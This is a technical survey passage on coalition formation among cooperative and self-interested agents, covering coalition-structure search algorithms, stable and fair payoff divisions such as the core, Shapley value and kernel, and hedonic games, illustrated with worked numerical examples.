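These exact methods can't handle hundreds of agents because they must store a value for every coalition. Heuristic methods look up or calculate only the values they need, but they offer no guarantee. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SALDAE, which moves between coalition structures by splitting one coalition or merging two.

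On the four-agent table, a simple version might start from the grand coalition, worth 140. Of the seven splits, the best are {1}, {2,3,4} and {3}, {1,2,4}, both worth 145. If the program continues with the latter, no further split or merger gives more than 145. But it has kept {1}, {2,3,4} on its list, so it can return to that structure and split {2,3,4} into {2} and {3,4}, which raises the total to 150. A program that only moved on from its latest structure could get stuck at 145.

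Whenever SALDAE finds a new best structure, it also examines a series of structures between the previous best and the new one, because two good structures may have useful features in common and a mixture of them could be better than either. SALDAE runs several searches at once from different starting points, and these searches avoid examining the same structures.

Taguelmimt and colleagues first compared SALDAE with two other heuristics, PICS and CSG-UCT, on problems with up to 20 agents, where ODP-IP could find the true maximum. All three had to stop by the time ODP-IP finished. With exponentially distributed values, SALDAE found the best division in 91% of cases, PICS in 7% and CSG-UCT in 5%. SALDAE used 10 processor cores, PICS 20 and CSG-UCT only one. SALDAE still did better than CSG-UCT when both used one core.

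For hundreds or thousands of agents, nobody knows the value of the best division, so Taguelmimt and colleagues measured how much each method improved on having everyone work alone. SALDAE did best in most of these tests, and PICS did about as well on some kinds of tables. This ranks the methods but doesn't show how close any of them came to the best division, which might be much better than anything they found.

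A proof that heuristics do well on typical tables would help to fill this gap. Majumdar (2025) gives one in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* for a random model with "sparse synergies". The model has a few groups, called templates, that share no members and each have a fixed positive value. A coalition earns the total value of the templates it fully contains, plus random noise drawn independently for each coalition. For example, if the templates {1,2} and {3,4,5} are worth 50 and 80, then {1,2,3} earns about 50 and {1,2,3,4,5} earns about 130.

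Majumdar's theorem states that a greedy method finds a division with close to the maximum value in polynomial time, while dynamic programming and standard integer programming need exponential time. The theorem assumes that the templates are among the greedy method's candidates and that the noise is small compared with the differences between their values.

Even under these assumptions, the result is less useful than it sounds, because the grand coalition contains every template and so earns the full 130 in the example, apart from noise, without any search. A dynamic programming method could check the grand coalition first. The proof also has a gap. It needs the noise to stay below a limit for all of the roughly 2ⁿ coalitions at once, but that limit is high enough only for a number of coalitions that grows polynomially with n. With so many independent draws, some coalitions will almost certainly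 exceed it. A more informative model would penalize large coalitions, so that finding the right division requires a search.

### When a group's value depends on its task

So far each coalition has had one value, but the same group may be good at one task and bad at another. Suppose two drones have one field to survey and one parcel to deliver. Alone, drone 1 would earn 10 for the survey or 3 for the delivery, and drone 2 would earn 9 or 2. Together they would earn 15 for the survey or 5 for the delivery. The best plan is to survey the field together for 15, because only one of them can survey it if they work separately, and they would then earn 12 at most. Valuing each coalition by its best task would count the survey twice and make working separately appear to be worth 10 + 9 = 19.

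Simultaneous coalition structure generation and assignment avoids this mistake by choosing the groups and their tasks together. Each coalition C has a value v(C, t) for each task t. The aim is to assign a group, possibly empty, to every task so that the total value is as high as possible. With n agents and m tasks, there are mⁿ possible plans, since each agent can go to any one of the tasks.

Dynamic programming works here too. Let F(C, j) be the most that the agents in C can earn from the first j tasks. Then

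F(C, j) = max [ F(C∖D, j − 1) + v(D, j) ],

where the maximum covers every group D within C that could do task j, including the empty group, and C∖D is the rest of C. As in DP, each agent has three possible positions, so m tasks take about m × 3ⁿ steps. For 20 agents and 5 tasks, this is about 17 billion steps, compared with 95 trillion possible plans.

Fredrik Präntare and Fredrik Heintz extended IP's grouping by size to this problem. They group divisions by how many agents each task gets, because sending one agent to the survey and three to the delivery is different from the reverse. *Hybrid Dynamic Programming for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment* (2021) combines dynamic programming with branch-and-bound. The hybrid outperformed both dynamic programming alone and CPLEX, a commercial integer programming solver, in all of their randomly generated tests.

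CPLEX is a weak baseline because it needs a binary variable for every possible coalition, or for every coalition-task pair when there are tasks. Even for ordinary coalition structure generation, Rahwan and colleagues report that it was much slower than both IDP and IP and ran out of memory at about 20 agents. Outperforming CPLEX shows that a specialized method helps, but not how that method would compare with a good heuristic on a larger problem.

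### Random tables and real tasks

Nearly all of these tests use tables of random numbers, and the choice of distribution matters more than most improvements to the algorithms. Changder and colleagues timed ODP-IP and ODSS on eleven distributions with 27 agents, averaging 50 runs for each. The following table shows the results for five of the distributions.

| Distribution | How it sets a coalition's value | ODP-IP, seconds | ODSS, seconds |
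|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | size times a random number from 0 to 1, most often near 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modified normal | about 10 per member, plus up to 50 for a random fifth of coalitions | 18 | 37 |
| Uniform | any number from 0 to the coalition's size | 169 | 161 |
| Exponential | size times an exponentially distributed number | 363 | 442 |
| Agent-based uniform | sum of the members' contributions, which vary with each agent's strength and by chance | 3,617 | 2,143 |

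ODP-IP took a second on the first distribution and an hour on the last. ODSS was faster on some distributions and slower on others, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the eleven. ODSS was slower on one of those four, the modified normal distribution.

Agent-based tables are probably hard because some agents are stronger than others. The most valuable coalitions of every size tend to include the same strong agents, so IP counts these agents several times in its upper bounds, as it did with agent 4 in the small example. Real robots and rescuers also differ in ability, so their problems may take closer to an hour than a second to solve.

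Even the agent-based tables bear little resemblance to real tasks in other ways. In nine of the eleven distributions, a coalition's expected value equals the sum of its members' expected values alone. On average, then, agents neither help nor hinder one another, and one group beats another of the same average strength only by luck. In the other two, each coalition gets an extra 5 on average, whatever its size. None of the distributions represents a task like moving a box that needs two pushers and a watcher, or planning costs that rise with group size.

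Near-perfect divisions can also be common by chance. Thirty agents can split into two groups of 15 in about 78 million ways. Under the uniform distribution, each group's value is drawn at random between 0 and 15, so the best of these splits is typically worth about 29.998, and no structure can be worth more than 30. A heuristic that comes within 1% of the maximum on such random values may do much worse when only one combination of skills will work.

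The tests of SALDAE include distributions meant to represent disaster response and the allocation of electric vehicles, which is a step towards realism. An exact method needs a value for every coalition, and 27 agents can form over 134 million coalitions, too many to measure in practice. The values would have to come from a formula or simulator based on the agents' skills and the tasks' requirements. If many agents are alike or only a few skills matter, a planner can use the much faster methods for agent types and skill games and may not need a general search.

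## Dividing the reward so that members stay

Cooperative agents only need to find the best division of the four agents, which is {1}, {2}, {3,4}. If agents 3 and 4 belong to different owners, they must also agree on how to split the 80 they earn together. An equal split fails because agent 4 would get 40 and could earn 45 alone. If agent 4 gets 45 and agent 3 gets 35, agent 4 can still propose a better deal to agent 1, who earns 30 alone. Agents 1 and 4 would earn 80 together, with 33 going to agent 1 and 47 to agent 4, so both would gain. Agent 3 would then have to work alone for 25.

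### Payoffs that no group can improve on

An outcome consists of a coalition structure and a payoff xᵢ for each agent, and the payoffs within each coalition add up to its value. Let x(C) be the total payoff of the agents in C, whether or not they currently work together. An outcome is in the core if x(C) ≥ v(C) for every possible coalition C. If x(C) were lower than v(C) for some coalition C, its members could leave, earn v(C) together and divide it so that each is better off.

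In the four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 work alone and get 30 and 40. Agents 1 and 3 could earn 60 as a pair, so agent 3 must get at least 30. Agents 1 and 4 could earn 80, so agent 4 must get at least 50. These two minimums add up to exactly the 80 that agents 3 and 4 earn together, so the only possible core payoff is (30, 40, 30, 50). This payoff also satisfies every larger group. For example, agents 1, 2 and 4 could earn 120 together, which is what they already get. The split between agents 3 and 4 is determined by what each could earn with agent 1, even though agent 1 works alone and gains nothing from it.

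A core outcome always has the highest possible welfare. In a core outcome, the members of any possible coalition together receive at least that coalition's value, because otherwise they would leave and form it. Any other coalition structure contains each agent exactly once, so the agents' total payoff is at least the sum of its coalitions' values, which is its welfare. The structure {3}, {1,2,4}, with a welfare of 145, therefore cannot be stable however its members share the money, because the agents would need at least 150 in total to give up the alternative {1}, {2}, {3,4}.

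Many textbook results assume that the grand coalition forms, which can exclude a stable outcome. Elkind and colleagues give the example of four identical agents, any two of whom can complete a task worth 1. The grand coalition earns 1, and no way of sharing it is stable, because some pair always gets less than the 1 it could earn on its own. Two separate pairs earn 1 each, and if every agent gets ½, nobody has a reason to leave.

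### When every split gives someone a reason to leave

If the value of {1,4} rises from 80 to 85, the four-agent example no longer has a stable outcome. The three pairs among agents 1, 3 and 4 now impose these conditions:

- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 60
- x₁ + x₄ ≥ 85
- x₃ + x₄ ≥ 80

Each of the three agents appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions and dividing by two shows that together they need at least 112.5. Agent 2 needs 40, which brings the total to at least 152.5. The highest possible welfare is still 150, so the core is empty.

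Bargaining could then repeat the same cycle of offers. Suppose agents 3 and 4 start by splitting their 80 into 30 and 50. Agent 1 offers agent 4 52 and keeps 33. Agent 3, now alone with 25, wins agent 4 back with 54 and keeps 26. Agents 1 and 3 then form a pair that earns 60, and take 32 and 28. This leaves agent 4 alone with 45, so it offers agent 3 30 and keeps 50, which restores the original split.

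The core can be empty even when working together is always best. In the postmen example, any two postmen save 3 by pooling their letters and all three save 4. Each pair must receive at least 3 to stay, which requires a total of at least 4.5, so two postmen can always do better by dropping the third. Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games* gives a borderline case in which the three pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70 and the trio is worth 120. The only core payoff is (50, 40, 30), and the core would be empty if the trio were worth any less.

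Elkind and colleagues describe convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller group within it. These games always have a core payoff. One such payoff comes from having the agents join one at a time, in any order, and giving each the value it adds. No group can then do better by leaving, because its members would add no more to the smaller group than they were paid for adding to the larger one.

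### Paying agents for what they contribute

A core payoff can seem unfair. Suppose a job worth 60 needs a crane and a truck. One agent owns the only crane, and three others each own an identical truck. The only core payoff gives the crane's owner all 60. If a truck's owner got anything, the crane's owner could hire an idle truck for slightly less.

The Shapley value is the best-known attempt at a fair division. The agents join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which it raises the coalition's value. Since this depends on the order, the Shapley value takes the average over all n! orders:

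φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the set of agents that join before agent i. In the crane example, the crane adds 60 unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its owner gets 45. A truck adds 60 only if it comes second, right after the crane, so each truck gets 5, including the two that do no work.

Elkind and colleagues list four properties that together single out the Shapley value:

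- The payoffs add up to the value of the grand coalition.
- An agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Two agents that always add the same amount get the same payoff.
- If the agents play two games, their payoffs in the combined game are the sums of their payoffs in each.

The first property assumes that everyone works together. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze adapted the Shapley value to coalition structures by applying it within each coalition separately. In {3,4}, agent 3 adds 25 if it comes first and 80 − 45 = 35 if it comes second, an average of 30. Agent 4 adds 45 or 55, an average of 50. The division for all four agents is again (30, 40, 30, 50).

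The match with the core is a coincidence, because the Aumann–Drèze value does not depend on what members could earn with outsiders. If {1,3} were worth 58 and {1,4} were worth 82, the only payoff in the core would give 28 to agent 3 and 52 to agent 4. The Aumann–Drèze value would still give them 30 and 50, so agents 1 and 4 would leave to earn 82 together instead of a total of 80. It would also split the 60 equally between the crane and its truck, although two other trucks are idle.

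Drawing one order at random and paying each agent what it adds when the agents join in that order takes less computation. On average, each agent gets its Shapley value. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed using cryptography to prevent anyone from rigging the draw. Each agent chooses an order, encrypts it and sends it to the others. Once everyone has done so, they reveal their keys and combine the orders by applying them one after another. If even one agent chose at random, the combined order is random.

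Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership*, object that an agent might change its key after seeing the others' orders. They suggest relying instead on the difficulty of finding a favorable order, which they prove is NP-complete even if the agent has full control over the order and each task involves only three agents. This protects small groups poorly, because an agent can try every set of predecessors. A cheating agent can also settle for any order that gives it more than a random draw would, even if a better one exists.

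### Balancing the members' outside options

The kernel takes outside options into account and always contains at least one payoff division for any coalition structure in which every coalition is worth at least the total its members could earn alone. It is defined using the excess of a coalition, v(C) − x(C), which is the total its members would gain by forming it. The surplus sᵢⱼ of agent i over agent j is the highest excess of any coalition that includes i but not j. This is the most i could gain without j if i's new partners kept their present payoffs and i took the rest.

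A payoff is in the kernel if, for every two agents i and j in the same coalition, either sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ or the agent with the smaller surplus already receives only what it could earn alone. In the second case, that agent would leave rather than give up more.

One can find such a payoff by starting with any acceptable split and having the agent with the smaller surplus give half the difference to the other. Suppose agents 3 and 4 begin with 35 and 45. Agent 4's best alternative is to join agent 1, which gives it a surplus of 80 − (30 + 45) = 5. Agent 3's best alternative is also to join agent 1, but its surplus is 60 − (30 + 35) = −5. The difference is 10, so agent 3 gives agent 4 5 units. They now have 30 and 50, and both surpluses are 0.

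When {1,4} is worth 85, the same calculation gives agent 3 a payoff of 27.5 and agent 4 a payoff of 52.5. Both surpluses are 2.5, so each agent could gain that much by leaving with agent 1. The kernel equalizes these possible gains but doesn't eliminate them, so the outcome isn't in the core.

In larger coalitions, each payment changes several surpluses, so the agents repeat the process until the differences are small enough. Airiau reports that this takes at most about n log₂(d/e) payments, where n is the number of agents, d is the initial difference and e is the difference they will tolerate. Reducing a difference of 100 to 0.1 among 30 agents takes at most about 300 payments. But before each payment, the agents have to search all 2ⁿ coalitions to find the surpluses, unless they agree to consider only coalitions of certain sizes.

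### Negotiating with the kernel

The payment process divides the value of coalitions that already exist. Shehory and Kraus (1996), in *A Kernel-oriented model for autonomous-agent coalition-formation in general environments*, combine it with a negotiation in which the coalitions form. Khalesi and Nord (2010), in *Kernel Stable Coalition Formation*, describe the steps:

1. The agents calculate the values of all coalitions within an agreed range of sizes. Each agent starts as a coalition of one.
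2. Each coalition, acting through a representative or by vote, proposes a merger to another coalition, including a division of the joint value.
3. Two coalitions merge if their proposals to each other match and both confirm. They inform the others and reject any remaining proposals.
4. The coalitions repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody has a beneficial proposal left or time runs out.
5. In an optional second stage, coalitions can also make offers to individual members of other coalitions, which may break those coalitions up.

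In the original four-agent example, agents 3 and 4 would each gain 5 by merging under a kernel division. Agent 1 would get 30 with either of them, the same as it earns alone, so it has no reason to merge. Agents 3 and 4 therefore form a pair. No further merger would raise the total, and the negotiation ends at the core payoff.

Shehory and Kraus distinguish the rules that all designers must agree on and enforce from the strategies that each agent can choose freely. In their simulations, the protocol raised the agents' earnings in reasonable computing time, and agents gained more as they formed more coalitions. *Feasible Formation of Coalitions Among Autonomous Agents in Nonsuperadditive Environments* (Shehory and Kraus, 1999) reports the same pattern.

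Higher earnings don't guarantee the best coalition structure. When {1,4} is worth 85, kernel divisions give agent 1 a payoff of 32.5 with either partner, agent 3 a payoff of 27.5 and agent 4 a payoff of 52.5. All three are indifferent between their possible partners, so agents 1 and 3 may merge first. Agent 4 then works alone for 45 and can't attract either of them with another kernel division. The welfare is 145, although two other structures are worth 150.

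Klusch and Shehory (1996), in *A Polynomial Kernel-Oriented Coalition Algorithm for Rational Information Agents*, adapt the idea to information agents, which are programs that customers pay to search databases. Each agent shares its data only with its coalition partners. In each round, coalitions exchange proposals that divide the reward according to the kernel, and all agents adopt the accepted proposal that was created first. Agents whose payoffs fall can respond with new proposals in the next round. The algorithm can stop after any round and still give every agent at least what it would earn alone.

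The work for each agent grows in proportion to n³ times the number of permitted coalitions. With 30 agents and coalitions of up to three members, that is about 120 million steps, compared with about 29 trillion if coalitions can be any size. However, limiting the size means the surpluses leave out any threat from a larger group, so a payoff that looks balanced when agents consider only pairs may be far from balanced once trios are possible.

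### How hard stable and fair payoffs are to compute

These payoffs can be hard to compute even when the game is short to describe. In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight, such as the load it can carry, and a coalition earns 1 if its total weight reaches a quota. Suppose the quota is 101 and one agent has a weight of 1. That agent's Shapley value is zero unless some group of the other agents has a total weight of exactly 100. Checking whether such a group exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so even telling whether an agent's Shapley value is zero is hard. If the weights are small whole numbers, however, dynamic programming can compute the Shapley value quickly.

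The core of a weighted voting game is easy to find if the grand coalition has to form. A stable split exists only if some agent is indispensable, and one can test this by checking whether the others reach the quota without that agent. If the agents can form several coalitions, Elkind and colleagues report that it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable outcome exists. With small weights, one can quickly check whether a given outcome is stable, but nobody had found a fast method for deciding whether one exists, and researchers conjectured that no such method exists.

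Conitzer and Sandholm study games in which a coalition's value is the sum of what it earns from separate tasks. Because Shapley values add up across games, one can calculate them for each task and add the results. With 30 agents and 100 tasks that involve three agents each, this requires 800 coalition values instead of over a billion. Checking whether a payoff is in the core remains NP-complete. A group that leaves takes part in all its tasks at once, so one can't judge its gain task by task.

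Another short description lists only the coalitions that are worth more than any division of their members. This shrinks the four-agent table from 15 entries to seven: the four single agents and the pairs {1,3}, {1,4} and {3,4}. A payoff that satisfies these seven satisfies all the others. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* that, with such a list, checking whether a given payoff is in the core is easy, but deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete. The decision is hard only because it requires finding the highest possible welfare. Once that is known, the rest is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

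### Paying agents to stay

If the core is empty, an outside party may be willing to pay to keep a structure together. In 2009 Yoram Bachrach, Edith Elkind and colleagues defined the cost of stability as the smallest outside subsidy needed to keep the structure stable. When {1,4} is worth 85, the agents need 152.5 in total, so the structure {1}, {2}, {3,4} requires a subsidy of 2.5. The stable payoff is (32.5, 40, 27.5, 52.5). The whole subsidy goes to agent 1, so that it keeps working alone instead of forming a coalition with others.

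The cost depends on the coalition structure. Keeping the structure {2}, {4}, {1,3} together would cost 7.5, because that structure earns only 145, and keeping the grand coalition together would cost 12.5. The three postmen save 4 but need 4.5, so the cost for them is 0.5.

Bachrach and colleagues proved that in a superadditive game with n agents, the total payoff needed for stability can be close to √n times what the grand coalition earns, but never more than that. With 100 agents, a sponsor might have to add up to nine times what the agents earn together.

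A fee for leaving can replace a subsidy. The least core contains the payoffs that minimize the largest gain from leaving. In the example with {1}, {2}, {3,4}, this gives agents 3 and 4 payoffs of 27.5 and 52.5, and charging any departing group a fee of 2.5 is enough to keep everyone from leaving. Riley, Atkinson and colleagues present a dynamic programming algorithm that finds an optimal coalition structure and a least-core payoff together. A fee costs the sponsor nothing, but it works only if someone can collect it from agents that have already left.

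### Hidden skills and false names

So far the agents have known one another's abilities. An agent that can hide a skill may gain by doing so, even if the skill would raise total welfare. Suppose a planner always chooses the structure with the highest welfare and pays Aumann–Dréze values. Agent 4 has a skill that would raise the value of {2,4} from 70 to 92. If it reveals the skill, the planner chooses {1,3}, {2,4}, worth 152, and pays agent 4 the average of 45 and 92 − 40 = 52, which is 48.5. If it hides the skill, it stays with agent 3 and gets 50, while total welfare remains at 150.

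A core payoff would remove the incentive to hide the skill here, because agent 4 would receive at least 50 after revealing it, but core payoffs do not remove this incentive in general. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that with five or more agents, no rule that always chooses a core payoff can ensure that a coalition's members never receive less when the coalition's value rises.

On the internet, an agent can also pose as several agents. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues showed in 2005 that both the Shapley value and the core are vulnerable to this. For example, suppose a rescue worth 90 requires a medic, a driver and a translator. One agent can be both medic and driver, and another can translate. Neither can do the job alone, so the Shapley value gives each 45. If the first agent registers under two names, one for each skill, the job appears to need three agents. The Shapley value then gives 30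 to each name, so the first agent collects 60.

An obvious defence is to pay for skills instead of names, treating each skill as a separate player. The medic-driver then gets 60 under any number of names. But this creates a new reason to hide skills. Suppose a job worth 60 needs a translator and either a medic or a nurse, and one agent has both medical skills. The Shapley value is then 40 for translating and 10 for each medical skill, so this agent gets 20. If it hides one medical skill, the other becomes indispensable and the agent gets 30.

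Yokoo and colleagues therefore defined the anonymity-proof core, a set of payment rules under which an agent gains nothing by hiding skills or using extra names. Such rules don't always exist, so the group also proposed a relaxed version that always exists. The description of either kind of rule can grow exponentially with the number of skills. In 2008 Naoki Ohta and colleagues introduced an anonymity-proof Shapley value, which always exists, is unique and has a shorter description.

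Agents can also lie in kernel negotiations. If agent 3 claims that it could earn 64 with agent 1 instead of 60, its surplus appears 4 higher, and its payoff rises from 30 to 32. Agent 4 could ask agent 1 to confirm the figure, but agent 1 may not know it. Blankenburg and Klusch (2004) ask whether agents benefit from such lies in Klusch and Shehory's algorithm and how much they can keep private without losing bargaining power. According to Khalesi and Nord, fraud is possible but impractical because of the calculations it requires. That may be true for large groups, but agent 3 needs only simple arithmetic to see that lying raises its payoff. The section "Choosing partners by trust and experience" covers kernel methods that allow for unreliable partners.

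### Splitting effort among several coalitions

An agent that can divide its time may not have to choose between partners. Suppose {1,4} is worth 85 and agents 1, 3 and 4 each split their time equally between the other two, so that each pair earns half its full value. Together they earn 30 + 42.5 + 40 = 112.5, which is exactly what they need to be satisfied. Agent 2's 40 brings the total to 152.5, more than any structure of separate coalitions can earn, and the payoffs (32.5, 40, 27.5, 52.5) are stable without a subsidy. This works only if tasks are divisible, and a delivery, for example, usually earns nothing when half done.

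Georgios Chalkiadakis, Edith Elkind and colleagues developed a general theory in 2010 of games in which a coalition specifies how much each agent contributes from its resources, and the coalition's value depends on those amounts. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a core outcome still has the highest possible welfare.

When coalitions overlap, an agent can leave one and stay in another, so stability depends on how its partners react. Suppose hauliers A and B share two jobs, each taking half of each haulier's time. They split a long-distance job worth 100 equally. A local job is worth 20, but A gets only 5 of that and could earn 8 by working alone in the same time. A would gain 3 by leaving the local job if B kept to the equal split on the long-distance job, but it could lose its 50 if B withdrew from that job too. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core,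 one for each of three possible reactions.

| Version | B's reaction if A withdraws effort | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | B ends both partnerships | A stays, because it would earn 16 alone instead of 55 |
| Refined | B keeps sharing any job that A has left unchanged | A quits the local job and earns 50 + 8 = 58 |
| Optimistic | B also accepts less effort on a shared job, if A bears the whole loss | A may cut back on the long-distance job too |

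Under the refined version, B can keep A in the local job by raising A's share from 5 to 8. Under the optimistic version, that may not be enough. Suppose the long-distance job would still earn 97 if A gave it only a quarter of its time. B would take its usual 50, leaving 47 for A, who could earn another 4 alone in the time saved. A would cut back because it would get 51 instead of 50. A payoff that is stable under the optimistic version is also stable under the other two, but it is harder to find and may not exist. A designer who relies on the conservative version has to be sure that B would give up 50 from a profitable job to punish A for leaving a minor one.

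## Agents that choose partners by preference

Agents cannot always bargain over how to divide a reward. Researchers who write a paper together cannot transfer their credit to one another, and other agents work under a fixed rule, such as an equal split. These agents can choose only which coalition to join.

A hedonic game models agents that choose partners by preference. Each agent ranks all the coalitions it could belong to, including working alone, and does not care how the other agents group themselves. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Dreze and Greenberg, 1980), which studied economies where people care about both what they consume and which group they belong to. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) used only rankings of coalitions, the version computer scientists now use.

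### Which moves make a structure unstable

A coalition structure is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another coalition or be alone. In *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Bullinger shows with two agents that such a structure may not exist. Agent x wants company, and agent y wants to be alone. Neither of the two possible structures is stable, because x joins y when they are apart and y leaves when they are together.

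The same kind of chase occurs in the four-agent table from the first section if every coalition splits its value equally. Agent 4 earns 45 alone and at most 40 in any group, so it leaves any group it is in. But whenever agent 4 is alone, agent 1 gains by joining it, because agent 1 gets half of their 80 and cannot get more than 30 without agent 4, so no Nash-stable structure exists.

Nash stability is demanding because an agent can move without any other agent's permission. Other notions of stability let some of the affected agents veto a move, or allow groups of agents to move together.

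| Notion | A structure is unstable if |
|---|---|
| Nash stability | one agent would gain by moving |
| Individual stability | one agent would gain by moving, and nobody in the coalition it joins would lose |
| Contractual individual stability | one agent would gain by moving, and nobody in the coalition it joins or the one it leaves would lose |
| Core stability | a group could form a new coalition that all its members prefer to their present ones |

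With equal splits, the structure {1,3}, {2}, {4} is individually stable. Agents 1 and 3 get 30 each and would both like to join agent 4, but agent 4 would refuse. The structure is also core-stable. Its welfare is 145, which is 5 below the maximum, because agent 4 would leave the pair {3,4} if it got only half of the pair's value.

A contractually individually stable structure always exists. Every permitted move makes one agent better off and nobody worse off, so the agents can never return to an earlier structure and must eventually stop. However, members can prevent a partner who wants to leave from doing so. In the two-agent chase, x and y together are stable in this sense because x objects to y leaving.

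Core stability here is like the core with shared money, except that members cannot compensate one another. Core stability neither implies Nash stability nor follows from it. In the chase, staying apart is core-stable because y would never agree to form a pair, but it is not Nash-stable.

### Why step-by-step moves can stop

In a group of 30 agents, each agent could belong to about 537 million coalitions, which is too many to rank individually. Under additively separable preferences, agent i gives every other agent j a number vᵢ(j), which is positive if i likes working with j and negative if it does not. It then ranks each coalition by the sum of these numbers over the other members, so each agent needs only 29 numbers. However, a sum cannot express that a medic and a driver are useful only together.

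If the numbers are also symmetric, so that vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i), a Nash-stable structure always exists. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, credits this result to Bogomolnaia and Jackson. The proof uses the sum of all the agents' utilities as a potential function, meaning a number that rises with every move an agent wants to make.

Suppose an agent leaves partners worth 2 to it for partners worth 5, so its utility rises by 3. Since the values are mutual, its old partners together lose 2 and its new ones gain 5, so the other agents' total also rises by 3. Every such move therefore raises the sum of all agents' utilities by twice the mover's gain. The sum cannot rise forever, so the agents eventually reach a structure in which no agent would gain by moving. Zhou and colleagues' delivery drones similarly settle on a plan because every change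 lowers its cost.

The chase has no such potential. If x values y at 1 and y values x at −1, each move raises one agent's utility by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The sum of their utilities never changes, so it doesn't limit the number of moves.

The agents may stop at a poor structure even when preferences are symmetric. Suppose four agents value each other as follows.

| Pair | Value to each member |
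|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 3 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 2 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | −2 |

If agent 1 joins agent 3 and then agent 2 joins agent 4, every agent gets 2. An agent that moved to the other pair would have one partner worth 3 and one worth −2, for a total of 1, so no agent moves again. Every agent would get 3 in {1,2}, {3,4}, but the agents cannot reach that structure by single moves that each benefit the mover. Agents 1 and 2 would both gain by leaving together, so {1,3}, {2,4} is Nash-stable but not core-stable.

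Suksompong extends the guarantee to games where larger sets of agents have a value of their own, as long as all members of a set value it equally. For example, a medic, a driver and a translator could each gain an extra 10 from being together. The potential is the total value of all the sets whose members are in the same coalition.

When preferences aren't symmetric, agents may keep moving even if a stable structure exists. Suppose agents x and y both like agent z so much that the three would stay together once grouped. If all three start alone, x can still keep joining y, and y can keep leaving, without either ever joining z. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) examines whether such sequences of moves converge.

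### How hard it is to find a stable structure

Checking whether a given coalition structure is Nash stable is easy, because each of the n agents can move to at most n other coalitions. But deciding whether a Nash-stable structure exists is NP-complete for additively separable preferences without symmetry, according to *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015).

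Bullinger proves the same for contractual Nash stability, under which only the coalition an agent leaves can veto the move. The proof combines small unstable games into a large one whose stability is hard to decide. It starts from the exact cover problem, which asks whether one can choose sets from a collection of three-item sets so that every item is in exactly one chosen set. Each item becomes a group of four agents that has no stable structure by itself. The agents that represent a set can stabilize the groups for its three items by giving one member of each group a partner. Further unstable groups use up the sets left over, so the chosen sets cannot overlap. The whole game therefore has a stable structure exactly when an exact cover exists.

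These difficulties extend beyond additive preferences. *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* (Peters and Elkind, 2015) identifies mild conditions on what preferences can express that make it hard to tell whether a stable structure exists. The conditions cover many kinds of hedonic game and most of the usual stability notions.

The core is harder still, because confirming that a structure is core-stable requires ruling out every group that might leave, and there are exponentially many. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) proves that deciding whether a core-stable structure exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete with additively separable preferences. This class contains problems of the form "is there a structure such that no group objects?", and computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. The problem remains as hard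 when preferences are symmetric, although symmetry guarantees that a Nash-stable structure exists.

Even with symmetry, that Nash-stable structure isn't easy to find. Gairing and Savani show that the task is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any local search problem in which a program can quickly find an improving step whenever one exists. The search always ends, but it may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a faster method that works in general. Finding an individually stable structure is also PLS-complete.

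Moves end quickly if both the old and the new coalition can veto them. In a symmetric game, an agent can then leave only if nobody in its coalition likes it, and can join only where nobody dislikes it. Once it joins a coalition with at least one friend, neither will let the other leave. Each agent therefore moves at most twice, for example once to escape enemies and once to join friends. Gairing and Savani find that moves also end quickly under majority voting if both coalitions must approve each move by more than half.

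Limiting coalition size made Shehory and Kraus's greedy method practical, but it helps less when agents choose partners by preference. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for contractual individual stability when coalition sizes have an upper limit. Its polynomial-time algorithm for contractual Nash stability requires a limit of two.

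### Choosing a task and a group size

An agent may care less about who its partners are than about the group's activity and size. *Group Activity Selection Problem* (Darmann, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a workshop with a free afternoon. Participants share the cost of a bus trip, so each wants at least a certain number of others to come. There is only one table for table tennis, so each player wants the group to be small.

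In the group activity selection problem, each agent ranks pairs of an activity and a number of participants, along with the option of doing nothing. With 30 agents and three activities, each agent ranks 91 options. The problem can be expressed as a hedonic game by adding a dummy agent for each activity. The dummy agents are indifferent between all coalitions, and the real agents find a coalition unacceptable unless it contains exactly one dummy agent.

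Chases can occur here too. Suppose the only activity is table tennis. Agent 1 wants to practise serves alone, and agent 2 will come only if it has one opponent. Agent 1 goes to the empty table, agent 2 joins, and agent 1 leaves. Agent 2 then leaves too, and the cycle can start again. Darmann and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of agents from two up, even with a single activity. They also show that finding an assignment that satisfies as many agents as possible is computationally hard, even if each agent only approves or rejects each option.

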